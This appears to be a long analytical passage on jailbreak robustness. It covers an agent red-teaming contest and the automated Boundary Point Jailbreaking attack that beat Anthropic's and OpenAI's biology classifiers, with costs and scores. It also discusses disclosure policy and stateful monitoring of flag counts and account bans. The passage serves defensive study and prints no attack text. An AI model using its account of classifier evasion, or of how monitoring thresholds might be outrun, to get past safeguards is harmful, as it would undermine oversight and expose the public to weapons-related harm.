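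The contest tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their operators' rules, for example by leaking private data. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some not in the contest.

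The institute compared each model's resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science questions, and reported an R² of 0.097. R² measures how well a straight line drawn through the data predicts one quantity from another:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a model's actual resistance, ŷᵢ is the resistance the line predicts from its GPQA score, and ȳ is the average resistance of all the models. An R² of 1 would mean the line predicted every model's resistance exactly, and 0 would mean it did no better than guessing the average each time. The R² of 0.097 means that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its resistance by only about 5%.

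More capable models resisted slightly better on average, with a correlation of about 0.31 (R² = 0.097). But if the comparison covered all 19 models, the sample is small enough that a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.67, which would be a fairly strong link.

Comparisons of individual models better support the sceptical view that more capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks succeeded at substantially different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its resistance to attacks did not improve proportionally. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported that giving a model more time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

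The contest also differed from the misuse that worried the institute. Many of the attacks hid instructions in material that an agent read while working for someone else, whereas a person seeking a biological weapon is the model's own user. GPQA measures scientific knowledge, which may have little to do with spotting a trick. Still, in its other testing the institute had seen no strong evidence that capability alone made models more resistant. It warned that a more capable model could even be easier to attack if the defences around it had not also improved.

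A company therefore can't assume that its next model will resist jailbreaks because it is smarter. The data don't show whether smarter models benefit more from the same safety training, because the companies had trained these models differently. Davies attributed the large gains in biology safeguards to targeted spending on separate classifiers and training against attacks. But in two years of testing, his team had answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

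## The finding of February 2026

By February 2026, the institute had broken every safeguard it had tested. This finding was new because software did work that skilled people used to do by hand. BPJ is an automated search that learns only from whether the system blocks each request. According to the AI Security Institute, it was the first fully automated black-box attack known to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. It was also the first automated attack known to beat GPT-5's input classifier, which reads what users send, without starting from human-written attacks.

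The claim about OpenAI is narrower, since it does not rule out earlier automated attacks that built on human ones. The claim about Anthropic depends on the word "fully", because in September 2025 Anthropic had described testers' software that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. That software started from an existing jailbreak.

Each company confirmed the claim about its own system. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers, and that BPJ would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty. OpenAI said it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten its input classifier without building on human-written attacks.

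A company only knows about attacks that it detects or that someone reports. Anyone who had built such a tool in secret would have had no reason to mention it, so "first" here means the first that the companies heard of. More importantly, both companies reproduced the attack with the institute, which is good evidence that the result is real.

The version of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is worded a little more cautiously. Its abstract makes only the claim about Constitutional Classifiers and qualifies it with "to the best of our knowledge". The institute's announcement still makes both claims.

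According to the announcement, only one attack had fully succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. Those hours come from the public challenge of February 2025. People had since found several universal jailbreaks in later versions, but breaking the classifiers had always taken a lot of human effort.

### How the institute ran the test

The targets were the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as they stood in November 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that Anthropic kept under its stricter protections. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave the model's best result from five tries at a long virology task as 0.89, above the 0.8 that the company treats as a sign that a model may need those protections.

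The institute's figures probably describe an older design of Anthropic's classifiers. The risk report says that Anthropic had altered the classifiers repeatedly to make them more robust and cheaper to run, and by then Anthropic listed Sonnet 4.5 as a legacy model. Anthropic began testing its newest design, which uses a linear probe, on real traffic on 1 December 2025.

All the test questions were about biological misuse. The institute ran the search on a few questions, then tried the resulting jailbreak on questions the search had not used. Without this second step, a high score could have meant only that the software had found a jailbreak for those few questions.

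The institute tested the two companies' systems on different questions. It had designed one set around Anthropic's rules, and for GPT-5 it wrote another that asked for long, detailed material that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. This was sensible, because a question that a company allows can't show whether its classifier works.

The institute scored the answers against a rubric, so an answer that includes four of ten listed details gets 40%, however well or badly it explains them.

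The institute also tried BPJ on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model instructed to label each request as one to block or allow. This target was much simpler, and the institute could discuss it more openly. Random guessing made no progress even against this target, so the number of queries alone cannot explain BPJ's success. Three published runs of BPJ against it each finished in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries.

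The companies' own classifiers took between 22 and 32 times as many. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and usually much longer, but it suggests that the companies' work on their classifiers had made attacks considerably harder.

### The scores and the price

Before BPJ, the average score was 0% on both systems. With it, the institute reported these results:

| System | Average score | Best score within 50 queries | Cost of the search | Queries in the search |
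|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, BPJ alone | 25.5% | 39.9% | $330 | 660,000 |
| Anthropic, with basic follow-up prompting | 68% | 80.4% | (same search) | (same search) |
| OpenAI | 75.6% | 94.3% | $210 | 800,000 |

Each query cost less than a tenth of a cent. The 660,000 queries against Anthropic cost $330, or 2,000 queries per dollar, and the 800,000 against OpenAI cost $210, or roughly 3,800 per dollar.

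People could not have done this by hand. One person sending a request every thirty seconds, day and night, would need about 229 days to send 660,000. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts during the entire bounty on Anthropic's newest design, less than a third of that number.

The search also cost only $330, less than 1% of Anthropic's maximum reward for a new universal jailbreak. That maximum is $35,000 according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and $45,000 according to the company's February risk report.

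The $330 price covers running the finished tool but not the months of research and development that the institute needed to build it, so not everyone with $330 could have carried out the attack. Reproducing it took a researcher at a leading company several weeks, even with the institute's help.

In a hypothetical example, four researchers earning $150,000 a year each would cost $300,000 over six months, about 900 times the price of the search against Anthropic. Someone starting from nothing would pay closer to $300,000, but each new search would cost only a few hundred dollars for anyone who already had the tool.

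The smaller bill is more worrying for a company. Even if the company learns to recognise and block the particular jailbreak that a search produced, whoever ran the search still has the tool. Their next attempt might cost about as much as the last, unless the company has also made the search itself harder.

### How to read the percentages

The 25.5% for BPJ alone against Anthropic is the average share of the listed details that the answers contained. Some coverage of the finding wrongly called these figures success rates, which would mean that BPJ alone failed against Anthropic about three times out of four.

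The same average can come from very different sets of answers. Every answer might contain about a quarter of the details, or about a quarter of the answers might be complete and the rest useless. A beginner might get little from the first set, while the second would explain some steps fully and leave others unexplained.

For the same reason, the figures are not comparable to the 4.4% of machine-generated attacks that got through Anthropic's early classifiers, or the 89% of biology requests on which the institute's earlier jailbreak worked. Those percentages are based on counts of attacks and requests, not on the details in an answer.

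The averages also leave out every attempt that produced no answer. Suppose that a share p of attempts gets an answer, and that those answers score s on average. If a failed attempt counts as zero, then:

average over all attempts = p × s

With an average score of 68% on answered requests, an attack that got an answer half the time would average 34% over all attempts. The institute acknowledged that its averages fall when it includes failed attempts, in which either the classifier blocked the request or the model refused.

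Measuring how often the safeguards hold requires counting the failed attempts. An attacker cares more about s, because a failed attempt can be repeated for a fraction of a cent. Failures matter more to the attacker if each one also brings the account closer to a ban, as it normally would.

The "best" column shows the average score of the best answers the institute could get to each question within 50 queries. The institute could identify those answers because it had the rubric. A beginner with conflicting answers and no rubric might well follow a worse one, but a more knowledgeable user could combine correct details from several answers and end up with more than any one of them contained.

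The 80.4% with follow-up prompting comes from fewer than fifty attempts at each question, because each attempt took several of the fifty queries. With BPJ alone, each attempt took one query.

The institute then used basic follow-up prompting to get fuller answers, and the average rose from 25.5% to 68% with the same jailbreak in place. Much of the detail was missing from the first answers because nobody had pressed the model for it, and the classifiers did not stop the model from supplying it when someone did. Quoting only the 25.5% figure therefore greatly understates the result.

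The questions, rubrics and models differed between the two companies, so their scores in the table are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 75.6% is higher than either of Anthropic's averages, which could mean that its classifier was weaker. It could also mean that GPT-5 had learned more of the listed details, or that the rubric for its questions was easier to satisfy.

The two claims also cover different amounts of each company's defences. Constitutional Classifiers check both requests and answers, but the claim about OpenAI covers only the classifier that checks requests, not the company's checks on GPT-5's answers and tool calls.

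The number of queries doesn't reliably rank the two classifiers either. OpenAI's took 800,000 queries and Anthropic's took 660,000, a gap of about 19% of their average. Search lengths on the simple stand-in had a standard deviation of about 16% of their mean. With that much variation, two searches against the same classifier would typically differ by about 18%. If searches against the real classifiers vary as much, the gap between the companies could easily be due to chance.

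### What "universal" meant

Here too, "universal" refers to the range of questions, not the range of models. The institute ran BPJ separately against each company's system, and each run produced its own jailbreak.

The method did carry over from one company to the other. The two companies had built their classifiers independently, and the same search beat both. This is arguably worse for defenders than a single text that worked on both, because a company can add a known text to its training data fairly quickly.

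Searching on a small number of questions was enough to make the jailbreaks universal. On the stand-in, a search that used only one question from the public HarmBench collection produced a jailbreak that also worked on questions about quite different subjects, though how well this worked varied with the question used. The institute does not know why a jailbreak found on one question works so readily on others, and listed this as an open problem.

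Because jailbreaks carried over, an attacker needed only one search to cover the subject. Otherwise, the attacker would have had to run a new search for every step in making a weapon. Dozens of searches would still have been affordable at a few hundred dollars each, but they would have required tens of millions of requests.

However, the evidence from the companies' systems is limited to biology, so the institute's results do not show whether the same jailbreaks would have worked on questions about chemical weapons or hacking.

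Anthropic has also been inconsistent in its public descriptions of how many questions a jailbreak must work on to be universal. In its 2025 safeguards report, it referred to "the majority of questions within a domain" when describing the attacks that worried it most. In the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues required detailed answers to all ten questions. On its current bounty page, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that works reliably "regardless of the input prompt", but offers rewards on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

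Under the strictest of these definitions, a high average would not be enough, because an attack could do very well on most questions and fail on one. Anthropic's statement that BPJ would have met its bounty standard is therefore evidence of universality that the 68% does not provide. Anthropic also had little reason to overstate the attack's success.

BPJ produced universal jailbreaks, the kind Anthropic had built its classifiers to prevent. When Anthropic introduced its stricter protections in 2025, it said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks, or to keep people from learning single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

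### The bans that did not happen

The most important limit on the finding is that the companies had exempted the AI Security Institute's accounts from enforcement. The institute said a standard account would probably have been banned because of the many flags the search triggered.

The exact number of flags matters less than the scale of the search. If only one request in a thousand had been flagged, the search against GPT-5 would have produced 800 flags. The true proportion was presumably much higher, since the search repeatedly tested requests against a classifier it could not yet evade.

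OpenAI had planned for "persistent probing for biorisk content", which its GPT-5 system card describes as the main route it expected attackers to take. When people tried to jailbreak GPT-5 on Gray Swan's testing platform, the system blocked them every four messages on average. When a user of a product built on GPT-5 is flagged, OpenAI can also withhold answers until its monitor has checked them. BPJ was persistent probing on an enormous scale, and the exemption removed the safeguard best suited to detecting it.

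Switching off account bans was a reasonable way to test the classifiers. If the companies had banned the testers early on, the institute would have learned that bans work and very little about how strong the classifiers were. But the result measures the classifiers without the bans, so it does not show that an outsider could have completed the search.

The test also does not show that an outsider would have failed. "Probably" is the institute's judgement, and the test could not measure how quickly a ban would have come because the accounts were exempt. By February 2026, according to its risk report that month, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" its slower checks on past conversations because it had not found them actionable enough to prioritise. Other enforcement may well have caught a search like BPJ, whose requests would have been conspicuous. Still, the argument that bans would have stopped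 the attack depends on how well Anthropic's monitoring worked.

### The part a person did

BPJ attacked only the classifiers. The institute used a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to get past the models' own refusals. "Fully automated" therefore describes the attack on the classifiers, not the whole process of getting a harmful answer.

This qualification is fairly small, because jailbreaks of that kind are easy to find. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that many effective and widely known jailbreaks still get around the refusals of most current models when no classifiers protect them.

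OpenAI's own tests suggest the same thing. On a set of difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields, GPT-5's main reasoning model avoided giving an unsafe answer about 92% of the time without help from the outside monitor. That rate is good for a single prompt, but much less reassuring against someone who needs to find only one approach that works and can then reuse it. An automated attack on the classifiers therefore matters even though a person had to supply the rest.

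### The attackers Anthropic had in mind

As the institute noted, Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled people, not a government red team with months to work. The institute said these people might have smaller query budgets, spend less time on an attack and struggle with the details of building something like BPJ.

In its risk report, Anthropic still had the same sort of person in mind, a non-expert who would need the model's help for weeks or months. It admitted that it could be wrong, and that someone might get a useful plan from one long session and carry it out without further help.

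Judged by that aim, the finding does not show that the classifiers failed. A beginner in biology with no experience in AI research would have had very little chance of inventing BPJ. The main obstacles were the skill and time required. The query budget is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the whole search cost $330.

The person who uses a jailbreak need not be the one who made it. Building BPJ took experts months, but using a finished jailbreak takes hardly any skill. Anthropic's plans already assumed that a beginner would look for a ready-made jailbreak. An attack that only experts can develop may therefore still help the beginners whom the classifiers are supposed to stop, if an expert passes on the result and the company is slow to notice.

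Rubric scores do not establish how much a beginner could do with the answers, because an answer can contain most of the listed details and still include a mistake that ruins the work. In a trial described in the risk report, people with access to a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Their plans scored 63% on average, give or take 13 points, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet, but every participant made at least one critical error.

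Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from such weapons was "very low but not negligible". But that trial used a model released in May 2025, and by the time of Fable 5 the company's assessment of how much its models could help a weapon-maker was considerably more serious.

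## What the institute published and what it withheld

The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about BPJ at least six weeks before publishing it on 17 February 2026. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute and started work on defences. Anthropic also shared early findings from its own defence experiments, which the institute acknowledged in its paper.

The institute then released a short announcement and a full paper, in which it explained the general idea, reported the results and costs, and recommended defences. To make the attack harder to copy, it held back its code, the attack text that had worked on the companies' systems and some details of the method.

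It is less clear how far the companies' defences had progressed by February. The AI Security Institute said in its announcement that both companies had "developed BPJ-specific mitigation measures", but in the paper it mentioned only "active mitigation efforts". Neither phrase means the measures stopped the attack, and the institute gave no results for them. It was still working with both companies to improve and test their defences, so it probably published before anyone had fully solved the problem.

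### How hard BPJ is to copy

The risk of publishing depends on how much work the paper left for an attacker. The institute knew that a leading company's researcher had needed several weeks, even with help. It also watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that anyone attacking a real system would need to do substantial further research and development.

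Watching the engineers was a good test because they worked from the document that attackers would have. But the institute did not report how many engineers took part, how long they had, how far they got or whether they used AI coding tools.

The several weeks the researcher needed are not entirely reassuring either. The institute had needed months to develop BPJ, so someone who knew the idea and could question its inventors apparently took less time. The work of one person is not strictly comparable with that of a team, but knowing the idea must have saved some work. An outsider with only the paper would know the idea but couldn't question the inventors, and would probably need longer than that researcher but less time than the institute.

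### The institute's reasons for publishing

The institute judged that publishing would do more good than harm. One of its three reasons was that BPJ is a general method that exploits basic properties of classifiers, so companies cannot remove the weakness with a single patch.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. But a company can block one particular jailbreak while the search that produced it still works. The institute thought that some defences on single requests could make BPJ slower and more complicated to carry out, even if companies can't eliminate the method.

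The institute did not wait for a patch because it might have waited indefinitely. But the lack of a patch also made publishing more dangerous, because attackers would have longer to use the published description. The institute's stronger argument is that many other organisations rely on classifiers and needed to know about this kind of attack. It had privately told the companies whose systems it tested, and it could hardly have contacted everyone else in confidence.

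According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google starts from a similar premise but concludes that disclosure programmes are not the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree with Google because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The institute also argued that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar ideas already and so would learn little from the paper. It called the central idea natural, and its paper cites published academic work on related problems going back to 2018. Davies, the paper's lead author, had said in December 2025 that he expected attacks by dedicated adversaries to become more complex, but the institute gave no example of an attacker working on anything like BPJ.

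Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. But using jailbreaks is much easier than inventing an automated search for new ones.

The claim that the idea was obvious is the least supported of the institute's reasons, and there is also some evidence against it. Anthropic had been offering tens of thousands of dollars for universal jailbreaks, and neither company knew of an earlier attack like BPJ. A criminal would not have claimed the reward, but an honest researcher with the same idea might well have.

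The most persuasive reason to publish was that defenders needed to know that checking requests one by one is not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI had invested heavily in such checks, and Anthropic had recently given lower priority to its slower reviews of past conversations. Other companies could have made the same choices without realising how much they were relying on one layer of defence.

If the institute had published only that warning and its test results, without the idea behind the attack, other companies would have had to take its word for the claim before paying for new monitoring, and outside researchers could not have examined the claim or developed defences. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether the institute needed to explain as much as it did.

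### The case against publishing

Research on attacks can help attackers as well as defenders, and this objection to publishing it applies strongly to BPJ. Before February 2026, anyone who wanted to automate an attack on these classifiers risked spending months on something that might never work. Publication showed them that it could work, roughly how to do it, and that a search cost only a few hundred dollars, which could persuade someone to try who would otherwise have given up. The institute also could not undo publication, whereas it could have waited and still published later.

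*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is useful for assessing this objection. It advises people who publish jailbreak research to consider whether they are only documenting a weakness or making it materially easier to exploit, how severe the weakness is, whether the attack transfers and scales, and whether developers can patch it.

By those criteria, BPJ called for a lot of caution. It drew out detailed answers about biological misuse, worked on two independently built systems, cost little per search and had no simple patch. The benchmark's list of what researchers may publish includes aggregate results, scoring methods, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples. Much of the institute's paper fits that list, but its explanation of the central idea arguably goes further. The benchmark came out eight months after BPJ, so the institute could not have followed it, but the underlying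 concerns were already familiar.

AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, could make this objection stronger. The institute based its estimate of several weeks on one researcher's work in late 2025 or early 2026. If agents can do much of the same work, withholding the details will give less protection than it did.

In September 2025, Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* quoted a similar warning from Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, that generative AI could quickly turn published demonstrations of software flaws into weapons. Curran was talking about demonstrations that come with code, and the institute released no code. But by 2026 researchers were training agents to reproduce scientific papers, including details not fully specified in the papers.

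*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, raises the same concern in biology, arguing that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological AI tools. In October 2026 the institute published a study of whether leading agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information, and what this meant for controls on access to those tools. BPJ is a different kind of software, but withholding its code protects it in much the same way, by making other people redo the work.

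An attacker using agents would still risk a ban during the search, and the companies' enforcement would matter even more. The institute's decision looks reasonable given what copying the attack required in February 2026, but the same decision about a similar method could be wrong a year later.

Smaller companies may also lack the means to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI had at least six weeks' notice and the institute's help, while companies the institute had not tested may have learned of BPJ at the same time as potential attackers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a study of 264 companies, found that they differ significantly in whether and how they acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI. It also cites an earlier case study in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report about language software.

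BPJ made little difference to many weakly defended systems, because an attacker who can use a basic jailbreak has no reason to spend weeks building an automated search. Publication probably created the most risk for companies with good classifiers but little monitoring of accounts. Their classifiers gave attackers a reason to use BPJ, and the companies might not have noticed the attack.

### How software flaws are usually disclosed

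In ordinary software, a company usually fixes a flaw before the person who found it describes it publicly. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out the steps. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the company confirms it, assesses its severity and fixes it. The company then tells the finder, who may check that the fix works. Under the toolkit's sample policy, the company replies within five working days, aims to assess the report within ten, and welcomes requests to publish once it has resolved the problem.

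This arrangement gives both sides a reason to cooperate, because the company gets time to protect its customers and the finder can expect to publish eventually. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the embargo, the period when the finder stays silent, traditionally lasted a few months. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinating body can deal with all of them, as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done since 1988.

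The institute followed the first half of this practice with BPJ, but its six-week embargo was shorter than usual, and it published while the underlying weakness remained. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that the approach used for software does not fit AI perfectly because programmers write the logic of ordinary software, whereas data shapes an AI model's behaviour. A flaw in an AI model can therefore be easy to exploit but hard to locate precisely. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and so no obvious date to end the embargo.

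The institute had considered some of these problems before. On 2 September 2025, it and the NCSC published *From bugs to bypasses*, about how far the methods used to disclose software vulnerabilities could help with AI safeguards. Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the institute wrote it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report ways around safeguards, including the bug bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had started.

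They advised companies to define clearly what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme would not automatically make a model safer. According to Rowe, they also warned that companies need mature security practices before starting a programme, or they may mishandle the reports they receive.

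The guidance was mainly for companies receiving reports, so it did not cover when a finder should publish a method that no company could fully fix. It also left open how public these programmes should be, how to judge severity without knowing where people will use a model, and how to handle attacks that transfer between models. Less than six months later, the institute had to decide for itself how much to reveal about a method that worked on two companies' systems.

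### When an individual finds a universal jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper faced a similar decision with much less support. In September 2025, while working at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Barton-Cooper realised that a few hours of changes could turn part of a research tool into a universal jailbreak. The original plan had been to release the tool's code, but in 2026 Barton-Cooper published test results for 23 models, withheld the jailbreak, and offered a fuller account on request to affected developers and government safety institutes.

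Withholding the attack text mattered more here than with BPJ, which had produced a separate jailbreak for each company's system. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak had taken hours to make and worked unchanged on several companies' models. Publishing the text would have given anyone a jailbreak they could use without further research.

Barton-Cooper also had much less access to the companies than the institute did. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report to SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, with screenshots of extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Some of the other affected developers fixed the problem, while some kept releasing new models without fixing it.

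Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several leading developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even with these contacts, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

The official routes also restrict what a finder can say later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons of mass destruction, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. If a participant in that programme had invented BPJ, Anthropic could have decided whether the public heard about it. The NCSC advises companies not to force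 such agreements on people who report software flaws.

These agreements serve a purpose, since a jailbreak published too early could cause serious harm. But researchers who refuse to sign have few safe alternatives, and many jailbreakers post their findings on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, while keeping prompts and harmful answers secret. The institute handled BPJ in a similar way, although it revealed more about the method than a general description might.

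They also propose an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports, notify every affected company at once and agree on an embargo. An early version appeared in July 2026, when researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. With a method like BPJ, such a body could warn other companies that rely on classifiers before publication, though each additional company it told would increase the risk of a leak.

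## Watching patterns of use instead of single requests

The institute justified publishing BPJ partly on the grounds that it had a defence to recommend. It advised against relying on checks of single requests. A classifier that judges each request separately keeps no record of those it has blocked, so it treats an attacker's 600,000th attempt exactly like the first. A monitor that counts blocked requests can reveal an attack before the attacker has a working jailbreak.

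Researchers call such a monitor "stateful" because it keeps a state, meaning a running record of earlier requests. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, write the difference down formally. An ordinary classifier makes a decision C(xₜ) that depends only on the current request, xₜ. A stateful one also uses the record, and then updates it:

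decision = C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

new record: Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the record before the request arrives and U is the rule for updating it. The record could be a single number, such as a count of flags, or a summary of every request from every customer.

Some of this was already familiar to the companies. The AI Security Institute cited account bans after repeated flags as an example of batch-level monitoring. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* also suggested borrowing from ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders check traffic as it arrives and afterwards, combine several kinds of evidence, and accept that some individual requests will get through.

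### Why an attack stands out

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. This is roughly the rate Anthropic measured on real traffic in December 2025, if nearly all of that traffic was harmless. Someone who sends 10,000 harmless requests should then expect about 5 flags. The search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. The institute did not publish how many the classifiers flagged, but if they flagged even one in ten, the search produced 66,000 flags.

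| Who sends the requests | Requests | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user with harmless requests | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| Biologist asking advanced questions | 1,000 | 21.5% | 215 |
| Automated search | 660,000 | 10% (assumed) | 66,000 |

Suppose also that flags on harmless requests occur independently, and that the company investigates any account with more than 20 flags. The heavy user would have about a one in 12 million chance of passing 20. The attacker would pass 20 after about 210 requests, or 0.03% of the search.

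The assumption of independence is too generous, because people tend to ask about the same subject repeatedly. The biologist's rate in the table is the false-positive rate from Anthropic's 2025 trial of fast retraining. At that rate, a biologist would pass 20 flags after about 100 questions. The biologist's share of flagged requests is also higher than the attacker's assumed share, so judging by share alone would single out the biologist instead of the attacker.

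A higher limit solves most of this. The biologist would reach a limit of 1,000 flags only after about 4,650 such questions, or 13 a day for a year. The attacker would still reach it after 10,000 requests, with more than 98% of the search left to run.

The number of flags can also mislead when a customer is very large. A business that passes on 132 million harmless requests would collect 66,000 flags too, at a rate of 0.05%, so the company has to consider the amount of traffic as well as the number of flags. The content of the requests also helps. A biologist would normally ask a different question each time. Many near-copies of requests that the system has already refused are a strong sign that someone is working on a jailbreak, according to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026).

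Margins this wide make the arithmetic fairly easy for a company that can link the requests to one source, but linking them is harder.

### An idea from image recognition

The approach is older than chatbots. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner applied it to software that labels pictures, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture very slightly. Finding the right change usually means submitting a long series of similar pictures, so they tried to detect the series instead of the final picture.

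Their monitor kept a temporary history of each account's pictures and measured the average distance between each new picture and its nearest neighbours in that history. If the distance was too small, the monitor reported an attack, and the company could close the account. They set the cut-off so that the monitor would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. They judged the monitor by how many accounts an attacker would have to open before succeeding, assuming that each account requires something such as a credit card or a phone number.

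That is a useful way to think about bans, which can make an attack expensive without making it impossible. The monitor easily detected the leading attacks of the time and withstood the adapted attacks that Chen and colleagues devised. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported that later attacks broke this defence and some of its successors.

### What a company can do with the pattern

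OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026 with a new family of three models, describes what can happen when an account collects enough flags to reach a set level of risk in biology, chemistry or hacking. The account may go to a closer automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, apply stricter filters, remove access to the most sensitive abilities, or ask the user to apply for a trusted-access programme. In more worrying cases it may suspend or ban the account.

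Steps short of a ban are sensible because a high count shows that something unusual is happening but not why. OpenAI says that its thresholds vary between products and will keep changing, but it does not list them. Publishing them would help attackers. Without them, though, outsiders can't work out how quickly a search like BPJ would have led to a ban on an ordinary account. The institute's test didn't answer that question because it used exempt accounts.

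Flag counts are most useful while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A finished jailbreak sets off few flags because it is designed to avoid them, so the company needs another way to detect it. One way is to go back over the logs, as Anthropic did with its slower classifiers. In 2025 it planned to test these classifiers on its own bounty programme, to see whether they could identify people who were getting past its defences. By February 2026 Anthropic had given this kind of review lower priority, while the institute was recommending more of it.

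Identity checks let the company attach a user's record to something more reliable than a username. Individuals who want OpenAI's more permissive settings for security work must verify their identity and turn on extra account protection, or they go back to ordinary access. OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, and the company considers both the institution and the intended use. Neither programme switches off monitoring or permits the most dangerous kinds of help. Access with fewer restrictions is worth stealing, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys, particularly those of customers whose use it does not filter.

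Fast retraining deals with jailbreaks that the company has already found. Anthropic's plan in 2025 was to take one to ten days to adjust a classifier, and weeks to months to address a fundamental weakness that needed a new kind of defence. BPJ belongs mostly in the slower category because it is a general method. Monitoring could still make retraining more useful, because a company that catches a search early gets many attack requests to train on before the attacker has a finished jailbreak.

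### Delay, privacy and wrongful bans

Delay matters more when the attacker can work faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a search sends ten requests a second. It would get through 660,000 in about 18 hours. If one request in ten were flagged, a live counter would reach 1,000 flags in about 17 minutes, whereas a daily review might not start until the search had finished. Live counting is therefore much better at interrupting a search, while slower review is better suited to finding out what happened and who else is using the result.

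Privacy is a harder problem. Counting flags requires very little data, but comparing requests means keeping some version of all of them, including the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries costs money and puts users' privacy at risk. They stored less data by keeping a compact numerical description of each picture instead of the picture itself.

If a company quickly deleted harmless requests and kept only the counts, it could not search old conversations after learning of a new jailbreak. A company also cannot compare requests from a customer whose data it has promised not to keep. Anthropic has a tool that sorts conversations into broad topics so it can study how its models are used in what it calls a privacy-preserving way. This helps it notice trends, but someone eventually has to look at an attacker's account to stop them.

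Monitoring can also lead a company to punish the wrong people. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. A wrongful ban is worse for a researcher than a wrongly blocked request because it could remove all access, possibly in the middle of a project, instead of withholding one answer. Vetting researchers in advance reduces this risk, but it takes time and is probably easier for a large institution than for someone working alone.

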